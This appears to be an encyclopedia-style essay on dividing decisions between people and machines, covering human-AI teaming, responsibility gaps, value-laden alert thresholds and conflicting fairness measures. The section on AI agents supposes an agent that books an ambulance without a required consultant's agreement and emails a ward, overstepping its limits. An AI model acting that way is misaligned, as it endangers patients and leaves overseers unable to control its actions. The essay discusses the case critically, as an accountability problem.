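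*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014) argues that automation can make the whole system perform worse if it doesn't reduce the operator's workload or only makes it more diffuse. Parasuraman and colleagues also accepted that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing it, so they checked the effects on people first.

Dekker and Woods advised developers to stop asking "who does what" and ask instead how to make automation an effective team player. De Winter and Dodou quote Gavan Lintern's reply that nobody who wants to work with engineers can seriously give up function allocation. Even if a hospital treats nurses and sensors as a team, one or the other has to count a patient's breaths. De Winter and Dodou add that theories about how people and machines complement each other are hard to test because they do not specify what to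 automate. They also think it unfair to accuse Fitts of treating people as replaceable parts, since much of his list concerned abilities that machines lacked.

The substitution critique gives designers a convincing reason to redesign the work left to people whenever a function moves to a machine, but it does not show that they can avoid deciding whether a person or a machine should perform the function.

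### Designing for joint work

In 2004, Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues tried to describe what being a team player would require of automation. Team members have to agree, at least tacitly, to work towards shared goals and to keep the cooperation from breaking down. They must be able to predict each other's actions and redirect each other when circumstances change. They also need common ground, the shared knowledge that lets them understand each other without explaining everything.

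Software can't agree to anything in the ordinary sense, so its designers have to make the agreement on its behalf. They might design the bed software to warn the doctor as soon as its data become unreliable, while she still has time to examine both patients. Improving the software can also make it less predictable. An update that makes the scores more accurate on average may still cause trouble for a while if the doctor has learned when to doubt the old ones.

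The roboticist Matthew Johnson and colleagues turned this approach into a procedure called interdependence analysis. Designers first break a task into the capacities it requires. They then ask whether the person or the machine could supply each one alone, could do so only unreliably, or would need help, and what help the other could give. To choose between the two patients, for example, the hospital needs their latest readings, a forecast of how much intensive care would help them, and an impression of how they look at the bedside. The software can supply the readings and make the forecast, though a doctor who has examined the patients could improve the forecast. The bedside impression has to come from a person.

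The designers then work out what each side must be able to observe, predict and direct. The doctor needs to see which data the forecast used and to know which kinds of patient it tends to get wrong. She also needs a way to enter what she saw at the bedside and have the software recalculate the forecast. Under Fitts's procedure, the designers would have assigned the forecast to whichever side was better at it, without working out these needs.

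A robotics team that included Johnson used this approach and came first in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the American military research agency, in which people directed simulated robots through disaster tasks. The win suggests the approach is practical, but the teams also differed in skill and software, so it's unclear how much the approach contributed.

Another assumption behind the ten levels is that every step towards more automation takes some control away from the person. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argued in 2020 that automation and human control can vary separately, so a system can have a high level of both. A phone camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the photographer chooses the picture, sees the result at once and can take another. This works because a bad photograph does almost no harm and anyone can recognise one. In the bed decision,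 the doctor may never find out whether the other patient would have done better, and she can't easily take the bed back. Shneiderman is therefore right that a system can combine the two, but this is hardest to achieve in the cases where people most want control.

A committee of the American National Academies reviewed the research on human-AI teams in a 2022 report. The committee found it useful to think of AI systems as teammates but wanted people to remain in charge, and it listed many research needs. Calling software a teammate does not settle who has the final say, since human teams usually have leaders too.

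### Who does the work and who may decide

Cummings (2014) wrote in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* that engineers had made little progress in balancing roles between people and computers, although they had recognised the problem more than 60 years earlier. The problem is difficult partly because "allocation" covers both doing the work and the authority to decide what follows from it. Some recent work treats the two separately.

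Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study the simplest kind of handover in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*. A person looks at a case and either acts herself or passes it to a machine, whose choice she does not review. She and the machine have different information, so each has to treat some different cases as if they were the same. She hands over a kind of case if she expects the machine to do better on it than she would. The designer tries to choose the machine's actions so that together they do as well as possible.

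An invented example shows why this differs from building the most accurate machine. Half of a hospital's patients have a condition that the doctor can recognise at the bedside but the software can't, and all of them need 6 units of a drug. The other half need either 0 or 10 units, depending on whether their records show pattern A or pattern B, which only the software can tell apart. Within each group, the two patterns are equally common. As in the model, the penalty for an error is the square of its size, so a dose that is 3 units wrong has a penalty of 9.

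If the software had to treat every patient by itself, its best option would be a compromise of 3 units for pattern A and 8 for pattern B, with an average penalty of 6.5. When the doctor treats the patients who have the condition, the average penalty for doctor and software together falls to 3.25. But the designer could instead ignore those patients and have the software give 0 units for pattern A and 10 for pattern B. Used alone, this version would have an average penalty of 13, twice that of the first. With the doctor treating the patients it would harm, the software treats the rest perfectly and the combined penalty is zero.

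Greenwood and colleagues prove that the gap between the best teammate and the best standalone machine can be arbitrarily large. They also show that finding the best teammate is computationally hard in general, although efficient methods exist for several broad kinds of case. A designer could instead keep adjusting the machine to the cases people hand over. In simulations, this often produced a good teammate but not always the best one.

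These are mathematical results and simulations, and the model depends on the doctor knowing which patients to treat herself. If she is ill one night and the hospital lets the software treat everyone, the software that works better with her becomes the more dangerous of the two. The model also takes the correct dose as given, whereas people may disagree about the correct choice for the intensive care bed even when they have all the information.

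Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026) address authority more directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, a framework for research in which people and AI systems both shape the work. For each activity, they record separately who performs it and who may make the decisions that follow. In Co-Scientist, for example, AI agents generate and rank hypotheses, but a human scientist selects which ones to test in the laboratory. Job titles can hide this distinction, since an AI agent labelled "critic" may find a serious flaw in an experiment but have no power to stop it.

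This framework divides authority by action, such as recommending, approving, stopping or reassigning work. A hospital could likewise let the software suggest a patient, the night doctor assign the bed, a senior doctor reverse the assignment, and the medical committee change the alert threshold. The threshold would then have a named owner, which it lacks in the four-stage model. The hospital could not use the framework to determine whether the committee was the right owner.

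Zheng and colleagues also warn that whoever chooses the evidence and options that reach a decision-maker can shape the decision without any formal authority to approve it. They regard human approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation or refer it to someone else. A Nevada referee with five minutes for each benefits case would struggle to do all of this.

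They suggest delegating routine, reversible actions broadly and requiring stronger authorisation for actions that are costly, risky or hard to reverse. This is sensible, but somebody still has to judge which costs count as high. They think an elaborate arrangement may not be worth the trouble for small, low-risk tasks that are easy to check.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework's proposed relationships in real scientific settings. To find out whether an independent critic improves research, for example, they suggest that researchers could run the same AI model on the same tasks with and without one. Both versions would need about the same total amount of computation, or the critic might get credit for gains that came from extra computation.

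Such a test also needs a trustworthy measure of success, and developers may not be the best judges of their own systems. Zheng and colleagues give the example of A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose developers reported making 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Other researchers disputed what the products were and whether they were new. According to a later correction, 36 of the 40 retained syntheses were confirmed, four were inconclusive, and the compounds were new to the laboratory's prediction platform but not necessarily to science.

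## The view that someone must be answerable

Engineers can record who has the authority to assign an intensive care bed without asking whether it would be fair to blame that person if a patient who didn't get the bed dies. Some philosophers think this question of blame is the main one about delegation. They think somebody should be answerable when a decision seriously harms someone, and that a machine might decide well and still leave nobody answerable.

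### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He began with the usual rule that the operator answers for a machine that works as specified and the manufacturer answers for one that doesn't. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Responsibility follows control, and the operating instructions mark where control passes from the manufacturer to the operator.

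Sometimes nobody had enough control over an outcome to be answerable for it. Suppose a technician steers a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a twenty-minute delay, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. People would call this an accident and share the cost. Matthias thought learning machines would make such cases common. Suppose instead that the vehicle steers itself. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on records it made after landing.

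His argument runs roughly like this:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot predict what it will do in a particular case, because its behaviour depends partly on what it has learned since it left them.
3. Its users often cannot control it either, because it works too fast for them or has information they lack.
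4. So some of the harm it does leaves nobody whom it is fair to blame.

The second premise is most convincing for machines that keep learning while people use them. Matthias gives the example of a system that controls the lifts in a ninety-floor tower and learns by trial and error. It has to try bad options to discover that they are bad, so its designer must allow it to make mistakes. One mistake might leave an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing him to miss an important meeting. But developers finish training many current models before release, so a hospital can test the version it will use.

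Matthias did not think statistics from such tests would help. Even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best possible performance, he wrote, that does not guarantee that a particular lift won't go wrong. This sets a very high standard of foresight. Much of the later dispute depends on whether people need to foresee the particular mistake or only the kind of mistake.

He did not expect society to give up learning machines, so he wanted morality and law to adapt. He mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together, but even if a law made the manufacturer pay for every such injury, there might still be nobody morally to blame.

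### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reaches a harsher conclusion about weapons. He argues that a war can be fought justly only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, partly because respect for the enemy requires it. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI system, that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The system has not malfunctioned, and may have calculated, for example, that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks who could be charged when the AI system directs the attack.

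The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If the weapon learns and makes its own choices, Sparrow thinks blaming the programmers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commanding officer took a risk by sending the weapon out, as an officer does when he orders artillery fire that may land off target. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons of his day, but he thinks it fails for a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer would then be blamed for a choice he did not control.

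That leaves the machine. To hold it responsible, people would have to be able to punish it, and Sparrow argues that punishment requires suffering of a kind that matters morally. If they punished it and it turned out to be innocent, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone's life.

He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who can make enough choices of their own to escape their commander's control but are not mature enough to be fully responsible. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

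Sparrow's argument is weakest where it excuses the officer. He concedes that if "autonomous" only means hard to predict, the comparison with artillery may be close enough. His argument therefore depends on the weapon choosing in some richer sense, which he says "must remain somewhat mysterious". Until someone explains that sense, an officer who knew the weapon might kill prisoners has little excuse.

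Others have tried to answer Sparrow. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command can settle who is responsible, because it already distributes responsibility among many people. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that someone could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, in return for the prestige of the position. This would give a dead soldier's family a person to question. But someone who took every precaution may not deserve punishment merely because he agreed to accept it. Armies and hospitals might also find it easier to appoint such a person than to make their machines safer.

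Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow did not expect it to last, because combat keeps getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link to the person approving. He also noticed that approval may not be enough. A fighter pilot might decide to shoot because software has marked an aircraft as hostile. If the label is wrong, the pilot made the final decision but had little chance of making it well.

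### Tracking and tracing

By the mid-2010s, campaigners and governments were calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons without having worked out exactly what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to give a definition that designers could use. They argue that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person might be able to influence only the less important parts of the process, might press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on, or might have no idea what the system can do.

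Their definition adapts work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who thought people can be responsible for what they do, even if earlier causes fully explain it, if they control it in the right way, which depends on responding to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to people acting through machines and give two necessary conditions for control.

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
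- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) say that the person whom tracing should find must know enough about what the system can and cannot do, understand that others may fairly blame her for its behaviour, and be able to do what her role demands. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci count staff and rules as part of the system, so a nurse who corrects a misleading score helps the hospital satisfy the tracking condition without anyone having to program moral values into the software.

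Suppose two patients need the last intensive care bed, and the hospital's medical committee wants it to go to the one who would benefit most. The software estimates benefit instead of the risk of dying, gives no ranking if important readings are missing, and lets the doctor add what she saw at the bedside. It therefore tracks the committee's reasons and the relevant facts. The doctor has learned which patients the software tends to misjudge, has time to examine both patients, and can give the bed to either. The head of the committee reads regular audits and can switch the software off. If the wrong patient gets the bed, the other patient's family can question the doctor and the head of the committee, who both understood what they were doing.

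In another hospital, a doctor approves every assignment, but the software underestimates how much patients on dialysis would benefit. The supplier's engineers know this but don't know that the hospital has a large kidney ward. The committee, which knows about the ward, doesn't know about the software's weakness. The doctor has one minute for each approval, and nobody has taught her how the software ranks patients. A man on dialysis loses a bed he should have had and dies. The doctor's name is in the log, but she could not reasonably have known better, and nobody else had both the knowledge and the power to use it. Tracing fails even though a person approved everything. The software may still track the committee's reasons well for almost every other patient.

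Someone may still deserve blame for the man's death. The committee could have asked the supplier which patients the software handles badly. If a competent committee would have asked, this one was careless, and part of its fault was leaving the doctor to approve decisions she could not judge. Tracing is therefore more useful as a requirement a hospital must meet beforehand than as a test of who is guilty afterwards.

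Tracking has a different difficulty, because the people involved may have conflicting reasons. The supplier wants to sell software, the committee wants to save lives, and a doctor may want the bed for her own patient. *Reasons for meaningful human control* argues that tracking, if it helps to settle who is responsible, also conflicts with moral theories that give everyone the same reasons, as many versions of consequentialism do. Someone who thinks the only reason that matters is to do the most good can ask whether the software did so, but has little use for asking whose reasons it followed.

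### Four gaps

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think people have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four gaps, which can occur separately.

| Gap | What is missing | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for a wrong | An automated car has an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain a decision to the people it affects | A doctor cannot tell her patient why the software reached its diagnosis |
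| Public accountability | An official who can explain a decision to the public | Private contractors can't or won't explain errors in the software an American state uses to allocate benefits |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | A technology manager sincerely believes that reducing her product's harm to users is not her job |

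All of these gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies have long made decisions with so many contributors that no individual seems to blame. Software can add to this problem by shifting discretion from the officials who meet citizens to programmers and data analysts, whose work the public seldom sees.

The distinctions also show why no single remedy is enough. A law that makes manufacturers pay for accidents does not help the doctor explain a diagnosis. Explainable software would help her, but an explanation that comes after a crash does not prevent that crash. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that blame doesn't always require explainable software. A military commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon that kills civilians can be blameworthy for that choice even if nobody can explain what the weapon did.

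### Whether there is a gap at all

That last point is close to what sceptics say about the whole problem. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer have argued that everyday ideas of accountability are adequate for the new machines. The strongest version of the sceptics' case starts from the fact that people can deserve blame for harm they didn't foresee in detail. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a playground is to blame even if he doesn't know which child it will bite. Similarly, a manufacturer may be unable to predict any particular output of its software but still know what kinds of mistake the software makes and roughly how often.

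This knowledge gives people duties. The manufacturer should test the software, limit what it can do and warn its customers. The hospital should train its staff and watch the results, and a doctor has duties to her patients whatever equipment she uses. Anyone who fails in these duties is negligent. Whoever puts the system into use is also responsible for that choice, because they knew it would sometimes fail. If everyone has done their duty and someone still gets hurt, it was an accident, like the loss of the vehicle in the sandstorm. So every harm is either somebody's fault or an accident, as was already the case before such systems existed.

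Matthias's own examples fit this account fairly well. The designer of the lifts could have capped the waiting time at five minutes, whatever the program learned. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and then injures a child, but the manufacturer could have limited its speed indoors. A program that looks for lung cancer gives false alarms because its designers wanted it to miss as few cancers as possible, a choice they can explain and defend. Matthias concedes in a note that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings. He treats this as a separate matter, but a sceptic would say it mostly answers the question of who is responsible.

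Johannes Himmelreich, another sceptic, has argued that commanders do have the relevant kind of control over autonomous weapons, because being in command can make someone responsible for what those under them do. Daniel Tigard, also a sceptic, thinks responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technology. Himmelreich's argument answers Sparrow better than Tigard's, because although people can criticise and correct a machine, a grieving family would get little from watching them do so.

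Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that AI may leave some harms with nobody to blame, but deny that this is always a problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable care, and society accepts this if it has made the risk as low as is technically feasible and has been fair to the people exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that engineers have settled standards for bridges, while people still disagree about what counts as reasonable care with AI. If the experts set that standard themselves, they may honestly conclude that nobody was at fault when the public would disagree.

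This seems right to me as a criticism of present practice, but it doesn't show that learning machines create a gap that careful people could not close.

 

The sceptics' position is harder to defend when many people each do slightly too little. In the dialysis example, the engineers could have written a clearer warning, the committee could have asked another question, and the doctor could have complained about having only a minute. The sceptics may be right that each deserves a little blame, but the man's family would still have nobody who could explain more than a small part of his death.

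Some of the disagreement is about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace it to an older dispute over how much weight to give to reactions such as resentment and gratitude. Careful engineers may not be responsible if that means being a fit target for resentment, but they usually are if it means having to explain a decision and put things right. Himmelreich and Köhler treat the responsibility gap as a problem of "conceptual engineering", working out which concept of responsibility people ought to use. The duty to explain and repair is probably the more useful concept for dividing work between people and machines, because an institution can assign it before anything goes wrong.

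### Gaps that people might welcome

John Danaher has argued that responsibility gaps can be welcome in tragic choices, where every option involves a serious wrong or loss. Suppose the two patients would benefit equally from the bed and whoever doesn't get it will die. A doctor who chooses between them may feel guilty for years, even if she chose well. If a machine chose instead, nobody would have to bear that guilt.

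Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that responsibility gaps are undesirable by nature, so a welcome one makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection is mainly about the phrase "responsibility gap". Danaher could avoid it by saying that it is sometimes good if nobody has to bear the blame, since the doctor's relief doesn't depend on what the situation is called.

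A better objection is that sparing the doctor doesn't require leaving no one answerable. The committee could have software draw lots when two patients would benefit equally, and explain that rule to both families. No doctor would have to choose, but someone would still answer for the rule. Wiener's example of shipwrecked men who drew lots to decide whom to eat shows what can go wrong when no one does. People who hand over a tragic choice may also stop asking how it arose. For example, a hospital with one free bed may have decided years earlier not to pay for a second.

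### Whether someone has to be there at the time

Having a person present when a decision is made does not guarantee that anyone can answer for it, as the doctor with one minute shows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cass similarly thought that even an expert user is less responsible if her employer makes her follow the software's advice or if she lacks information about the case. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) found that overseers in a simulated drone task also felt less responsible for a crash if software had left them only one option.

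Answerability also doesn't always require someone to be present when a decision is made. Suppose the first hospital lets its software assign beds at night without a doctor's approval. The head of the committee could still answer for a bad assignment if she knew the software's weaknesses when she allowed this, limited the cases it could decide, checks the results, and can withdraw it. She would have to defend the arrangement rather than the individual assignment, which is a real defence if the arrangement was good.

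Much depends on how soon she can withdraw it. Suppose the software assigns 300 beds a month and makes a serious mistake in 1% of cases. She should expect about three serious mistakes before she can act if she checks once a month, but fewer than one if she checks every week. Her decision about how often to check is therefore partly a decision about how much harm she is prepared to answer for.

Having a person answerable at a distance is not enough in two situations. The first is when a single mistake would be so grave that withdrawing the system afterwards would be little use. The philosopher John Ladd argued that people must remain able to take back control wherever a computer error could be disastrous. His argument supports having a person present when the decision is made only if that person has the time and information to catch the error. Otherwise, it supports not using the system at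 all.

The other is where someone is entitled to reasons about their own case that nobody worked out in advance. A committee that adopted a simple rule can tell a family how the rule applied to their father. Legislators who adopt a sentencing system that has learned from thousands of cases can explain why they adopted it, but perhaps not why a particular defendant got four years instead of three. Someone must be able to give the defendant that reason. They could do so after reviewing the sentence the system proposed, but they must be able to change it if they find no good reason for it.

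### AI agents

An AI agent uses tools to pursue a goal through many steps, with little instruction between steps. Suppose a hospital tells one to free two intensive care beds by morning and gives it access to email and the ambulance booking system. One patient cannot leave until a consultant agrees. The agent books an ambulance without that agreement and emails the ward that the transfer is going ahead. Nobody had told it to do this or thought to forbid it.

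An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where an AI system can do more on its own than anyone can properly answer for or put right. According to the article, this happens because no single person controls every link in the chain, the system acts faster than people can intervene, and the law has gaps. But the article rejects the system's autonomy as an excuse, because people decided how to train it, what to let it do and where to use it.

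Both points apply to the ambulance. The hospital could test a risk score on past patients, but it could not list every sequence of actions open to the agent. It could, however, list the agent's permissions. Whoever let the agent email wards without confirmation should have foreseen false or premature messages, even if they couldn't have foreseen this one. So with agents, the person to question is often whoever granted the permission, and a hospital can record who that was more easily than it can explain the agent's reasoning.

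*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and that two narrower ones should replace it, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A division like this is useful for the hospital. If nobody can find out who allowed the agent to book ambulances, the hospital needs better records. If the hospital knows that a junior technician gave permission, it should give that power to someone who understands what an early transfer can do to a patient.

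This approach is limited because an agent can combine permissions that each look harmless into something harmful. If the hospital gave it very broad access, the sceptics can easily answer that granting it was careless. Matthias's argument is strongest where the permissions were narrow, the testing was thorough and the harm was still a surprise. Speed makes such cases more harmful. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and 1% of them are seriously wrong, it will make about 100 serious errors before anyone reads the log the next morning.

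## Can value choices be separated from technical ones?

Wiener and Moor both wanted people to choose the ends but were willing to let machines work out many of the means. This division would also make it simpler to decide who answers for what. In a hospital, for example, the medical committee would answer for the software's goals, and the engineers would answer for whether it achieved them. But the division works only if people can separate the choice of goals from the technical work, and philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether scientists can do that.

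### How sure is sure enough

Scientists of the time generally accepted that values affect which problems they study, but they regarded that choice as coming before science proper. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that values also enter the central work of testing a hypothesis. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
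2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. How bad a mistake would be is a moral question, so scientists make value judgements as part of their job.

People would want very strong evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they would accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before the first atomic explosion, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wanted to know why they had settled for that probability, and whether they had consciously asked the question. Statisticians had standard confidence levels for such decisions, but he quoted a textbook's statement that these had become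 established "without any rigid theoretical justification".

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept any, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose tests make it 99% probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no dangerous virus (the figure is invented). A doctor might think this too low for vaccinating children, while a vet might think it high enough for pet monkeys. If a scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, that verdict will be wrong for one of them, but both can use the probability.

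Jeffrey admitted that science did not look like this, since physics textbooks list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probability. Software that predicts risk fits his proposal much better. A deterioration model can give every patient a score and let each hospital choose its own threshold.

### From the cost of errors to a threshold

Jeffrey used a standard rule for making decisions under uncertainty. For each action, the decision-maker multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the action with the highest total. His example was a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. If she thinks a soaking is as bad as an afternoon's skating is good, she should skate. If she thinks it is five times as bad, she should stay off the ice, although her beliefs about the ice haven't changed.

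The rule also gives a formula for the alert threshold. Let p be the probability that a patient will deteriorate, C_FP the cost of a false alarm, and C_FN the cost of missing a patient who deteriorates. If the software flags the patient, there is a probability of 1 − p that the alarm is false, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it doesn't flag the patient, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is better when the second cost is larger, which happens when p is above

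p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed patient is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the two are equally bad, it should be 0.5.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients. The software correctly estimates that 800 of them have a 5% risk of deteriorating, 150 have a 20% risk and 50 have a 70% risk. On average, 40 of the 800, 30 of the 150 and 35 of the 50 will deteriorate.

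| | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients flagged | 200 | 50 |
| False alarms | 135 | 15 |
| Patients missed | 40 | 70 |
| Total cost if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm | 495 | 645 |
| Total cost if they are equally bad | 175 | 85 |

The predictions are the same throughout the table, but the lower threshold is better if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and the higher one is better if the two are equally bad. The two settings differ only in how they treat the 150 patients with a 20% risk. Flagging them catches 30 who will deteriorate and raises 120 false alarms, so it is worth doing if a miss is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, which two doctors could disagree about even if they agreed on every prediction.

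The same arithmetic can also show what values a threshold implies. Edelson and colleagues compared two eCARTv5 thresholds, 97 and 94. Lowering the threshold from 97 to 94 would have caused roughly 20 more false alarms for each extra patient caught. A hospital that prefers 97 to 94 is therefore treating a missed patient as less than about 20 times as bad as a false alarm, even if no one on its committee has considered the ratio.

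The formula treats every false alarm as equally bad, which is doubtful if tired nurses start ignoring alerts after the first fifty. It also counts a flagged patient as no loss, although an alert helps only if somebody can do something for the patient. The hospital could investigate both problems, and what it learned might change the right threshold even if its values stayed the same.

### Values inside the prediction

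So far the division between ends and means has worked quite well, because the software supplied the probabilities and the committee decided how bad each outcome would be. The division would be complete if producing the probabilities required no value judgements.

Rudner had expected this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 20% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 20%, so the same problem arises. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that they might be fatal to it. Even if scientists can avoid the problem his way, developers can't, because they have to choose one model to release, and they could have built many slightly different ones that would have given the same patient different scores.

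Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists can make harmful errors when they choose a method, describe their data or interpret their results, so they should consider the consequences of error at each stage. In one of her cases, different groups of experts examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years. The groups counted different numbers of cancers because they had different standards for what counted as one. A strict standard misses some real cancers and makes dioxin look safer than it is, while a loose one makes it look more dangerous and may lead to needless regulation. Someone who receives only the final risk estimate cannot correct for this choice by setting a cautious threshold, because they don't know whether the estimate is too high or too low.

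Developers make a similar choice when they decide what a model should predict. eCARTv5 counts a transfer to intensive care as a deterioration. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 patients become dangerously ill in each of two groups. Doctors transfer 80 of them in the first group but only 50 in the second, perhaps because patients in the second group need an interpreter and have more trouble describing their symptoms. The rest recover slowly on the ward. A model that can tell the groups apart, but little else, will estimate a risk of 8% for everyone in the first group and 5% for everyone in the second. With a threshold of 6%, it will flag everyone in the first group and no one in the second. Its predictions of transfers are accurate, but they are a bad guide to who is ill. The committee might debate the threshold without discovering this, unless somebody explained what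 "deterioration" meant.

The training method can also favour some patients. Developers often train a model to minimise its average error across all the records. A group that supplies 2% of the records then counts for only 2% of that average, so the model may serve it badly while performing well overall. The developers could give that group's records more weight, but this would make the model somewhat less accurate for everyone else. How much accuracy to give up is a value choice that they can't settle by measuring the patients.

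Facts and values are still distinct. A committee's wish for fewer alarms is a reason to raise the alarm threshold, but it isn't evidence that patients are healthier. Separating the two is hard in practice. The committee can change the threshold in an afternoon, but changing the training data or the outcome the model predicts requires a new model, and the committee may not know that anyone chose them.

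### Measures of fairness that conflict

A committee that knew about all these choices might still be unable to get everything it wanted. Suppose, using invented figures, that a court jails defendants whose estimated risk of missing their court date is above 50%. The risk score is always either 20% or 60%, and it is equally accurate for two groups of defendants: in each group, exactly 60% of those who score 60% would miss court if released.

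| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| With a score of 60%, so jailed | 50 | 10 |
| With a score of 20%, so released | 50 | 90 |
| Would miss court if released | 40 | 24 |
| Jailed, though they would have returned | 20 of 60 (33%) | 4 of 76 (5%) |
| Released, though they would miss court | 10 of 40 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |

A score means the same thing in both groups, which seems fair. But among defendants who would have returned to court, those in group A are about six times as likely to go to jail as those in group B, which seems very unfair.

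The court could try to make the error rates equal. If it also jailed 60 of the 90 people in group B who have a score of 20%, group B's rate of wrongly released defendants would fall from 75% to 25%, the same as group A's. But it would then jail 68% of the people in group B who would have returned (52 of 76), compared with 33% in group A, reversing the earlier gap in that rate. Only 26% of the people it jailed in group B would have missed court, compared with 60% in group A, although the two groups had been equal on this measure before.

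Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, showed that this problem is general. Let b be the share of a group who would miss court, r the share of jailed defendants who would have missed it, and m the share of those who would miss it whom the court releases. The share of reliable defendants whom the court wrongly jails is then

b/(1 − b) × (1 − r)/r × (1 − m)

For group A this is 0.67 × 0.67 × 0.75, or 33%, and for group B it is 0.32 × 0.67 × 0.25, or 5%. If b differs between the groups and r is the same, the two error rates cannot both be equal across the groups, except in extreme cases such as perfect prediction. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores that can take many values.

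These results followed a public dispute about COMPAS, the commercial risk score that American courts use. Critics pointed out that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to have received high scores. The company behind the score replied that a given score meant roughly the same risk for both groups. Both sides could be right about the figures because they were using different measures of fairness.

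The mathematics shows which combinations are possible, but the court still has to decide which kind of unfairness is worse. It could reduce the conflict by using a more accurate score, and sending text reminders or paying bus fares might narrow the difference between the groups. Technical improvements can sometimes make a value choice less painful, which is a good reason for the people working on each to talk to one another.

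### Whether Moor's prohibition can be kept

Moor (1979) would let computers make almost any decision except those about what people's basic goals and values are and which of them take priority. In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, a reply in *Minds and Machines*, the ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) suggests that this prohibition is impossible to keep because of the nature of values and how they are intertwined in computer decision making.

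The examples above give her view considerable support. Software cannot flag some patients and not others without weighing misses against false alarms in some ratio. If a developer leaves the threshold at 0.5 because that is the programming tools' default, the software treats the two errors as equally bad, even though nobody has judged them to be. That weighting may affect thousands of patients before anyone notices it.

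Moor gave more dramatic examples of what he wanted to prevent, such as a computer promoting the welfare of computers at people's expense or treating inconsistency as a sign of good reasoning. People can forbid these things without removing every value from their software. But Moor's prohibition also covered priorities, and that part is most vulnerable to Johnson's criticism because thresholds and fairness measures contain priorities.

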